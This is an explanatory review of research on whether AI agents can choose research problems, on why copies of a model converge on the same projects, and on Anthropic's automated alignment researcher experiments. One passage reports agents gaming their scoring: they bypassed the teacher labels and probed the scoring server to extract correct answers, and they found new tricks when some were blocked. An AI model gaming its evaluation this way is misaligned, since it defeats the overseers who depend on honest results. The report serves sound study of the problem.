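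Choosing experiments within a task is easier than choosing the task. Suppose a team asks an agent to reduce sycophancy. The agent tries a change, measures how often the model backs down when challenged, and knows within hours whether the change helped. If it didn't, the agent has lost only a few hours of computing and can try something else. But if the team asks whether to spend the next year on sycophancy or deliberate deception, no single score covers both. The team will wait much longer for a result and will get one only for the problem it picked, so it may never learn what work on the other would have produced.

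Benchmark designers remove the risk that a problem has no solution. Jaffe and Sherburn accepted only tasks on which an expert could do far better than a simple baseline within 40 hours. A researcher choosing a problem has no such assurance and has to estimate whether the problem is solvable, which is a large part of the choice.

Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. When they put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes that the ability to choose problems is improving as fast as the ability to choose experiments, but TasteVal provides no evidence for this.

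Anthropic's internal data also concern choices within a project. *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments in which an Anthropic researcher, working with Claude, took a detour while investigating a problem such as a crashing training run. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. The model's step was judged better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

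Anthropic selected moments at which a person had gone wrong, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of winning. The company warns against reading the result as a like-for-like comparison, and the improvement between models is more informative than either percentage. Anthropic still lists choosing which problems matter among the areas where people have the advantage, but it suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

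In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, people set the question but provided no score. The agents proposed sensible directions, but experts rejected the papers they produced. The logs show how the agents chose between those directions. One agent planned to spend about two days comparing three methods, but after five hours it had some encouraging results from the first and dropped the other two without testing them. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

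An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but didn't change direction. This was partly because the reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Two papers are a small sample, and the models have since improved. Still, these agents failed to notice that an approach wasn't working when there was no number to show it, which is the part of research that TasteVal makes easy.

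### Choosing between directions

A few studies come closer to testing problem selection by having models choose between research directions. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) described what 19 recent machine-learning projects had tried and found, then had eight models choose between pairs of possible next steps. In each pair, one step was recommended in the project's own paper and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time.

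A model choosing at random would pick the authors' option in both orders for 25% of pairs, pick the other option in both orders for another 25%, and switch for the remaining half. The models switched for only 13% to 29% of pairs. They picked the authors' option both times for 45% to 67.5%, and the other option both times for 15% to 36%. Most of their choices were therefore real preferences, including some that went against the authors. About 67% to 80% of those disagreements remained when the question was reworded. Different models also tended to disagree with the authors on the same pairs. For 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the other option. Such shared preferences could introduce bias if many laboratories rely on similar models.

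People didn't agree with the authors much more often. In a small pilot with ten participants and 23 of the pairs, 61% of answers matched the authors' recommendation. Participants saw each pair in only one order, so the comparable figure for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed most, is about 76% (the 67.5% of pairs on which it agreed both times, plus half of the 17.5% on which it switched). The comparison is rough because the pairs were not the same, but it gives no sign that models are worse than people at guessing what authors will recommend.

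People did better than AI models in a test of judging alignment research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%, and most models did little better than guessing. When the two proposals addressed different questions, which is closer to choosing a problem, Fable 5 agreed in 69% of 74 pairs. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the size of the gap between models and researchers is uncertain.

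A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. People usually take longer than that to decide what a laboratory should work on for a year. The reader also objected that Fable 5 seemed to do little reasoning and could not search the web.

The largest study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares what groups of agents and people choose to work on. Agents built on six language models read the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. One language model summarised each document as a type of contribution, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan, and another checked which of these matched. Matches on rarer elements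 counted for more. The researchers used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a community is working on but rarely arrive at its concrete approaches. In one analysis, however, the agents covered the field well only when software first assigned each one a topic. The researchers counted the distinct tasks that human papers and each group of agents worked on in automated research. The human papers covered 200. Agents that were free to choose covered 36, and agents that saw a list of the area's most common topics covered 39. The number rose to 125 when the software assigned topics in proportion to how often they appeared in earlier papers, and to 192 when the agents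 could also see each other's proposals.

This analysis used a single, fairly cheap model, and none of the six models in the study was among the strongest available. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen et al., 2026) also found that strong models produce a range of reasonable ideas, but that this range is narrower than human researchers' and systematically different from it.

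### When agreement is the wrong measure

All of these studies of directions compare a model's choices with the choices of people. This would be a fair test if the people were nearly always right. Suppose one of two directions really is better, a paper's authors pick it with probability $h$, and a model picks it with probability $m$. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$hm + (1-h)(1-m)$$

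Suppose, for illustration, that the authors are right 60% of the time. A model that is always right would agree with them in only 60% of cases, while a model that copied them, mistakes included, would agree every time. Any model that scored above 60% would share some of the authors' mistakes.

Measuring how often a model agrees with people about which problems are worth pursuing can still help identify poor judgement. As long as those people are right more often than not, better independent judgement raises the model's score, so a model that does no better than chance probably has little judgement to offer. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can also get one by imitating those people. The measure fails when a model becomes as good as the people it is compared with, which is when a laboratory would most want to rely on it.

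Two of the studies contain direct evidence of this problem. In the test by Trehan and Chopra, the authors' recommendation was usually the option worded more like the project description. A rule that always picked that option would have agreed with the authors on 80% of pairs, more than any of the eight models, without understanding the research. In *IdeaTaste*, the model whose ideas matched the most human papers, Llama 4 Scout, received the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100, when experts reviewed a sample of proposals without knowing their source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose ideas matched among the fewest papers, received the highest average, 46.9.

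Some disagreements also look reasonable. Trehan and Chopra used one project that had built an AI assistant for scientists, which sent requests to the correct component 90% of the time. Its authors wanted to connect it to more computing systems. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to make it reliable over long tasks, because ten steps in a row would all go right only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). When Trehan and Chopra asked the model to predict what the project's authors would choose, it correctly picked connecting more systems. It apparently knew what they were likely to want and had a reason for preferring something else. The test counts this as a divergence, whether or not the reason was good.

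Citations have a similar weakness. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defined good taste as the ability to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Leading models did badly, but the researchers suspected the measure was flawed. Trehan and Chopra point out that citations also reflect how well known the authors are, where they publish and whom they know. A model that learned to predict citations might learn to recommend fashionable topics from famous laboratories.

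Publication in the following year also partly reflects fashion, funding and available equipment. If a model proposed a direction in 2026 that people neglected until 2029, the proposal would count against the model. Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and had reviewers compare proposals that matched a human paper with proposals that matched none. On expected success, the unmatched proposals trailed human papers by 26 points, while the matched ones trailed by 15. The researchers infer that the unmatched proposals were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

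That is probably true of many of them, but the evidence is limited. The gap in overall rating was about 11 points for both groups. The reviewers estimated success from a description, which the experiments that carried out ideas showed to be unreliable. They also identified the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, so the review was not really blind. The human papers had an advantage too, because researchers had already carried out that work and seldom publish ideas that fail.

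Agreement among experts can be a misleading standard too. Before the safety researchers in *TASTE* discussed the proposals, they agreed only about 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by letting pairs of researchers talk and then keeping only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores. This makes the test more reliable but removes the contested cases, where a better judge would help most.

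### How to tell good judgement from disagreement

When a model and experts disagree about which research direction is better, testing both can help show whose judgement is better. Researchers could collect cases in which the model consistently prefers one direction and experts prefer another, and give each direction to a separate team with the same budget. The teams and the assessors shouldn't know who preferred which. The model's low agreement scores would be evidence of good judgement if its directions produced better results more often than not, and of poor judgement if the experts' directions did.

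How much work this takes depends on how large the difference is. If the model's option were better in 70% of disagreements, a standard test would need about 47 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 60%, it would need about 190. Si and colleagues' experiment needed about a hundred hours per idea. At that rate, 190 pairs would take nearly 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of one person's work. Agents can do small experiments far more cheaply. In Kanke's study, it cost about $15 for one agent to propose five experiments and have another agent run them.

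Kanke suggests a further test that is closer to real research. An agent would receive a fixed budget, divide it among its own proposals, and change the division after the first results. Human researchers would do the same with an equal budget, which would provide the missing human baseline. The test would show whether the agent funds the experiments that turn out to be worthwhile. The comparison should also include simple rules, such as funding whichever idea came first, because in Kanke's study that rule was about as good as the agent's judgement.

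Running the experiments shows which direction worked better, but not which problem mattered more. The only way to find that out may be to wait. Researchers can record which neglected problems a model recommends now and which ones people recommend, then check in several years whether work on each set proved useful. The recommendations would have to stay private until then, because if researchers acted on them, a prediction could come true simply because the model had made it.

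## Do many AI researchers end up on the same problems?

AI agents that each choose problems well can still produce poor results as a group. If a laboratory starts a thousand copies of one model and every copy picks the same excellent problem, the copies duplicate much of each other's work and none works on the other excellent problems.

### Why it helps to spread out

The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this problem among human scientists in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He pointed out that the most reasonable choice for each scientist can be bad for science as a whole. If everyone works on the approach most likely to be right, nobody makes progress when it turns out to be wrong.

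Suppose a problem has two possible approaches, of which exactly one is right. Approach A is right with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.4. Each researcher on the right approach has a one-in-five chance of solving the problem, independently of the others, so $n$ researchers on it succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^n$. Researchers on the wrong approach never succeed. If $a$ out of ten researchers work on A and the rest on B, the problem gets solved with probability

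$$P(a) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.8^{a}) + 0.4\,(1 - 0.8^{10-a})$$

If all ten people work on approach A, the group's chance of success is 0.54. The best split is six on A and four on B, which raises the chance to 0.68 even though the four on B think their approach is probably wrong.

This happens because each extra researcher on an approach adds less than the one before. The first person on A raises the chance of success by 0.12, the second by 0.096 and the third by 0.077. The first person on B would add 0.08, so the third researcher should go to B instead. However many researchers there are in this example, A should have at most two more than B, and a hundred researchers should split 51 to 49.

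Kitcher also argued that ambition can produce a good division of labour without anyone planning it. If the researchers on the successful approach share the credit equally, some will prefer B because they would share it with fewer people. In the example, seven settle on A and three on B. At that point nobody expects to gain by switching, and the chance of success is 0.67. AI agents usually have no such reason to avoid a crowded problem. They don't compete for credit unless someone sets up a competition, and they often can't see what other agents have chosen.

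Variety also helped in an experiment with AI agents, although it concerned methods for solving a problem and not the choice of problem. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, examined 11,000 attempts by agents at 75 machine-learning competitions. They recorded what type of model the agent planned to train in each of its opening ideas, up to five per attempt. They measured the variety with Shannon entropy,

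$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ideas that use type $i$. Entropy is zero if every idea uses the same type, and it rises as more types become equally common. Agents with higher entropy won more medals. This could simply mean that stronger language models know more methods, so the researchers also changed the variety directly. They told agents running on one model, DeepSeek R1, to come up with similar ideas. On 22 competitions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one design of agent and 8.4 with another. The new instructions also dropped a request for some simple and some ambitious ideas, which may explain part of the fall.

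### Why copies of one model choose alike

Copies of a language model differ only in what they have been shown and in the software around them, whereas human researchers differ in training, equipment, friends and past failures. A model chooses its words partly at random, but copies that weigh the same considerations still tend to reach the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as "low variance" for this reason. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half decided to build either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to each other and divided up the work. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

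A sensible reason can lead every copy of an AI model to the same choice. *The Same Dice*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website built by instances of Claude, describes a small experiment in which forty fresh copies of one Claude model each had to pick one of the site's twelve programmes of work. All forty picked the same one. One copy explained that it could finish and check that programme in a single night, which was an equally good reason for the other 39 to pick it.

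Copies that are told to choose differently can still make the same choice. When forty copies had to name a number from 1 to 100 that few of the others would give, 18 said 60. Most had looked for a source of randomness, found the same session identifier, and turned it into a number in a similar way. When each copy received its own random token, no number came up more than twice. Picking numbers is very different from picking research problems, but any group of identical agents needs something that differs between them before they can make different choices.

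Research agents have also converged when working on real projects. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve a language model by training it further. Four agents could choose from 447 datasets, and within an hour each had picked the same one as its largest source. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. None ran a controlled comparison with another dataset, and later attempts to diversify failed. By the fourth day, all four were refining a single model. The agents could read each other's files, so some of this convergence may be imitation.

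Using models from several companies may reduce this overlap less than one would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own style of answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier study compared the similarity of answers to the same request with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Two poems about time will resemble each other more than a poem resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. After they corrected for this, some extra similarity remained, but less than the original study suggested. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

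Copies of the same agent don't always end up pursuing the same ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight independent runs of one agent on a single research task. The runs settled on five different families of ideas, and none left its first family, even after much more computing. The eight copies therefore explored a wider range of ideas than one would have, but with some overlap.

### How concentrated are AI-generated ideas?

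*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest measurement of whether AI researchers converge on the same problems. Tang and Yang identified 155 research areas in 12 fields, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power, by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. In each run, an AI system received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and had to propose a new idea. The systems combined five language models with five frameworks: a single prompt, and versions of the AI Scientist, Co-Scientist, ResearchAgent and Agent Laboratory. Every framework included an instruction to be novel, and one required an idea "unlike anything seen before". The systems produced 219,655 usable ideas.

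To compare so many texts, Tang and Yang had a language model summarise every idea and human paper in the same format. An embedding model then turned each research question and method into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

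Breadth is the average distance between two ideas in the same research area. For $n$ ideas, with an angle $\theta_{ij}$ between ideas $i$ and $j$,

$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - \cos\theta_{ij})$$

The human figure is the breadth of the papers that the AI systems started from. The next measure is the distance between an idea and the average of its five starting papers, and the comparison is with human papers that later cited at least one of those five. Frontier coverage is the share of the field's most frequent 10% of keywords in the following year that appear anywhere in the ideas.

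| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's frontier | 28.5% | 36.5% |

AI ideas were closer together than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, they were slightly more spread out (by 0.008, which is not statistically significant), but they still stayed closer to their starting papers and covered less of the frontier. Mixing systems closed a little over a third of the gap in breadth between AI ideas and human papers. Ideas from two different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average, and ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart.

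Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was used in only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, and those 2,400 all started from papers published in 2022. Its ideas were the most concentrated of all, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily produce more varied ideas, but one model and one year are limited evidence.

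The distances are also hard to interpret. A gap of 0.045 in breadth is 7.5% of the human figure, but nobody knows how many neglected problems that represents. Two studies that use the same vocabulary to test opposite hypotheses may get nearly identical vectors. The task probably also accounts for part of the gap. An idea that combines five papers will tend to lie between them, so a collection of such ideas will be less spread out than the papers. But a human paper may cite one of the five only for a statistical method and be about something else entirely, which would put it further away.

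Frontier coverage gives higher scores to ideas on the topics that become most popular, so it does not measure crowding. It therefore has the same weakness as other tests that use agreement with people as the standard.

Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of the AI ideas asked a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. Three language models checked the classification, and all three agreed on 74% of the questions. Tang and Yang give no comparable figure for people, many of whom also spend their careers finding new methods for old questions. Still, a laboratory that gives thousands of agents the recent literature and asks for new ideas should expect mostly new ways to work on problems already in that literature. Any crowding around particular problems in the literature would then carry over to the agents' work.

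### Sixty projects or 890

All the systems in that study received papers to start from. Averroes Labs, a group that studies AI research agents, instead gave 120 agents only a broad field, AI safety, and let each choose its own project. According to Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, the agents' choices overlapped as much as if they had split evenly across about 60 projects.

Sixty is the effective number of projects, meaning the number of equally popular projects that would produce the observed amount of overlap. The usual way to calculate such a figure is to ask how often two researchers picked at random have the same project. If a share $p_i$ of the researchers chooses project $i$, this probability is $\sum_i p_i^2$, and the effective number is

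$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose half of a group works on sycophancy and the other half spreads evenly over fifty other projects. The group has 51 projects, but two randomly chosen members work on the same one slightly more than a quarter of the time, so the effective number of projects is just under four. This figure also depends on how narrowly one defines a project. "Sycophancy" would produce many more matches than "sycophancy in medical advice when the patient objects".

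Averroes Labs then had the agents choose by a weighted random draw. Each agent divides the field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each. Based on these examples, it weights each option by how much promising work that option contains. It then picks one with a random number generator, because language models are bad at making random choices on their own. The agent repeats these steps within the chosen option until it reaches a single question that a first experiment could test.

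An agent might give honesty a weight of 0.4 within AI safety, sycophancy 0.5 within honesty, and one particular sycophancy experiment 0.2 within that. If it chose at random in proportion to these weights, it would pick this experiment with probability $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. If a hundred agents did this with the same weights, about four would end up on the experiment. If each agent took its favourite option instead, all hundred might end up on it.

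With the draw, the effective number of projects rose to about 890. It can exceed the number of agents, 120, because it is calculated from the share of pairs of agents whose projects match, and matches had become rare. The 120 agents form 7,140 pairs, of which about 119 would match at an effective number of 60 and about eight at 890. An estimate based on so few matches is imprecise, but the difference between the two conditions is far too large to be due to chance.

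The practical gain is smaller than the ratio of 890 to 60. If 120 agents choose at random among 60 equally popular projects, they cover about 52 of them. Among 890 projects, they cover about 112. The draw would therefore roughly double the number of projects that at least one agent works on. With thousands of agents the gain would be much larger, because only the agents choosing among 60 projects would run out of new ones.

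The random draw made the difference. Agents that listed options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help. This fits the experiment with the forty copies of Claude, which could avoid each other only once they had a source of randomness they didn't share.

In Kitcher's example, if ten agents each pick A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, without communicating, they solve the problem with probability 0.66 on average. The best planned division gives 0.68, and putting everyone on A gives 0.54. Choosing at random is worthwhile in this example only with five or more agents. A single agent succeeds with probability 0.12 if it works on A but only 0.104 if it chooses at random.

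Averroes Labs didn't measure how much the draw lowers project quality. The loss depends on how much worse an agent's other options are than its favourite project, and on whether the agent can tell which are better. Kanke's agents picked their most valuable experiment more often than chance would have, so ignoring their rankings entirely would have led to worse choices, but a weighted draw ignores them only in part. To measure the loss, researchers would have to carry out both projects picked by the draw and agents' favourite projects, then compare the results. Averroes Labs nevertheless recommends the draw to agents that choose freely within a broad field, in a letter it wrote for them to find online.

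A shared list of who is doing what could spread agents out without randomly sending any of them to projects they consider worse. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, agents that received assigned topics and could see each other's proposals covered nearly as many distinct tasks as human researchers. But agents have to check the list at the right time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while building software to read a common file format. Within 13 minutes, two of them had built the same two features. One had announced what it would do next, but the other had not checked the notes since the announcement.

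In the society of 936 AI scientists, agents that saw each other's scores crowded around an early leader, so a system that shows only the best results may make crowding worse. *Agora* (2026) is designed to avoid this by recommending neglected lines of work alongside the leading ones.

### People concentrate too

Human researchers don't spread their attention evenly across problems, so it would be unfair to expect AI agents to. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally attention is divided among keywords with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets all of it. The coefficient was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's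 language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Of more than 900,000 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, 53.81% were into AI.

Human researchers narrowed the field in this way well before AI agents could choose research questions. The study doesn't show that the transformer caused the narrowing, since investment and computing power grew over the same years. It also tracks ideas through the words in abstracts, but *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words.

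The evidence is mixed on whether AI tools have added to this concentration. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers before and after 2022, when language models came into wide use. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it had been falling for years and has fallen slightly more slowly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, it fell faster after 2022, but much of the similarity between papers in those fields comes from standard passages that publishers require.

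Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026) that AI tools increase the impact of the scientists who use them but narrow what science as a whole studies. This would be the reverse of Kitcher's hopeful case, in which ambitious researchers spread out because a neglected problem offers a better chance of credit. If a tool makes some problems much easier to publish on, ambition draws everyone towards those instead.

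It can also be right for everyone to work on the same approach. In the example with ten researchers, all ten should work on A if its probability of being right is above 0.88, because the tenth person on A then still adds more than the first on B would. This threshold rises quickly with the number of researchers, and with thirty it is above 0.998. A laboratory with thousands of agents would need to be almost certain of one approach to justify neglecting the other completely.

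That conclusion assumes that each extra researcher adds less than the one before, which isn't always true. If neither approach can work with fewer than eight people, splitting ten people six to four guarantees failure. Large experiments often need a minimum number of workers, as do long proofs that many agents build together. Duplicated work can also serve as a check. One of the two agents that built the same features recorded its version as an independent confirmation of the other's. But copies of a model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

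Lu, Bao and colleagues accept that concentration can be an efficient way to develop an approach that works, but they worry about which alternatives will remain afterwards. Most of the field dismissed neural networks, on which all current language models are based, for decades, and they were available in 2012 only because a few people had kept working on them. Since nobody can reliably predict which neglected idea will succeed next, the researchers argue for continuing work on many of them. This is a good argument for some spread, but it doesn't establish how much, and a field that funded every neglected idea equally would have few resources left for the approaches that work.

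### When a rumour attracts the agents

In mathematics, AI agents have begun to work on the same problems because people direct them to. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI companies realised they could use the list as a benchmark. One team led by Google DeepMind ran its model on 700 of the open problems, and another later solved 9 out of 353 for a few hundred dollars each. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he no longer sees a point.

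In a series of posts in September 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that promising problems are now the scarce resource in mathematics. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians then have a reason to keep promising directions to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. In the posts, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Tao also worried that fruitful open problems are being used up without being replaced.

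Working on a good problem can be worth more than its answer. A doctoral student who spends two years on one learns to do research and may develop a method that applies to ten others. If an AI agent produces only the answer in a weekend, the student loses a reason to continue and may never develop the method. In October, Terence Tao said that OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-written manuscripts had disrupted some junior researchers' projects, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026).

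So far the evidence for a retreat into secrecy is the judgement of well-placed mathematicians, and some experience suggests the opposite. Quanta Magazine also describes Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time. He used to work alone, but since he became active on Bloom's site, people contact him with ideas and ask him to join them. Faster answers are also a benefit, particularly for problems that nobody was working on. And mathematics may be unusually exposed, because an agent can attempt a problem for a few hundred dollars, whereas laboratories couldn't start a thousand trials overnight in response to a rumour about a promising drug target.

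But if Tao is right about the incentives, secrecy would also make crowding harder to prevent. Shared lists work only if people and laboratories say what they are working on. A researcher who hides a project to protect it from other people's agents also hides it from people who would have chosen a different problem if they had known about it.

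## What happened when AI systems chose their own direction in alignment research?

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which groups of AI agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs) chose their own approach to an alignment problem. The agents outscored human researchers in both experiments. In the second, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that picked their own. This is the best evidence so far for letting AI systems direct alignment research. However, people had chosen the problems and how to score them, so the agents chose only their methods, the second of the five levels of delegation.

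### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model trains a more capable one. It stands in for a problem people may soon face, how to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) first trained a small model, the teacher, on a task with correct answers. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, they trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers to measure how well it could do, called the ceiling.

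The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task from its original training, and the labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, the PGR on language tasks was about 0.5. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues warn that people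 supervising a superhuman system may make different kinds of mistakes than a small model does, so a method that works when a small model supervises a larger one may not work when people are the supervisors.

### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that looked for better ways to train the student. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and both had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. They could submit predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. They reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000,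 or $22 per agent-hour.

One of the unusual methods compares each label from the teacher with the way the student internally groups similar examples, then trains only on the half of the examples where the two fit best. It reached 0.75, and the researchers describe it as "alien". They also report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. If people had needed to approve each direction in advance, they might have blocked some of the ones that worked.

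The comparison gave the agents several advantages, though. They started with the researchers' code for the existing methods, had many more working hours, and could invent new methods, whereas the people tuned existing ones. They could also check their work against the test as often as they liked. When a team tries many methods on one test and keeps the best, luck pushes up the winning score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited checking made their test set part of the search for methods.

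Results on tasks that the agents hadn't worked on are therefore a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how two of the methods did on such tasks. The best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

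The researchers also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Performance rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. According to the technical write-up, this method had a PGR of 0.78 and was not the agents' best, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as their best. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale. The tested method relies on the student having a clear preference between two answers before training, and Sonnet's preferences on the production data were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences badly, but also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given.

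Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server for the five predictions they were least sure of. They changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted, and if the score went up, the new answer was right. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others.

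### Giving each agent a different start

The nine agents that reached 0.97 chose their directions only partly on their own. The researchers gave each one a different starting point, and the agents worked out the rest. Clark, in *Import AI 454*, quotes the researchers as calling these starting points "very ambiguous and short". One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with "unsupervised elicitation", which means drawing out what a model knows without labels.

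A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions. They soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic says it still reached almost triple the human score. The researchers sorted every idea into one of eleven families and tracked the Shannon entropy across the agents, a measure of how varied their ideas were. Entropy collapsed quickly in the undirected team but not in the team with assigned directions.

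In trials during development, detailed guidance worked worse than vague guidance. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance and gave them to the agents. The ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded sensible didn't work, so agents wasted compute on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad result. A fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, write code, test) also lowered performance, because agents went straight to full experiments when a quick check would have shown that the idea rested on a false assumption. The researchers didn't test these findings at full scale.

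*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also found that agents with identical instructions produced similar ideas. The ideas from ten such agents were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 41 clusters, compared with 39 for a single agent and 74 for a team with specialist roles.

### Ten failures and a hidden test

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten kinds of model misbehavior (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). These included sycophancy, deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each kind, the researchers picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

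In each run, four agents first survey the literature, and then five AARs work on the same failure in parallel. In each round, an agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web, ranks a few possible methods, and writes a "mini-paper" about its first choice. The mini-paper explains the method and why it should work, cites at least five earlier works, and sets out the data and training settings. The agent writes it before training the model, and the software then freezes the text so that the agent can't rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome.

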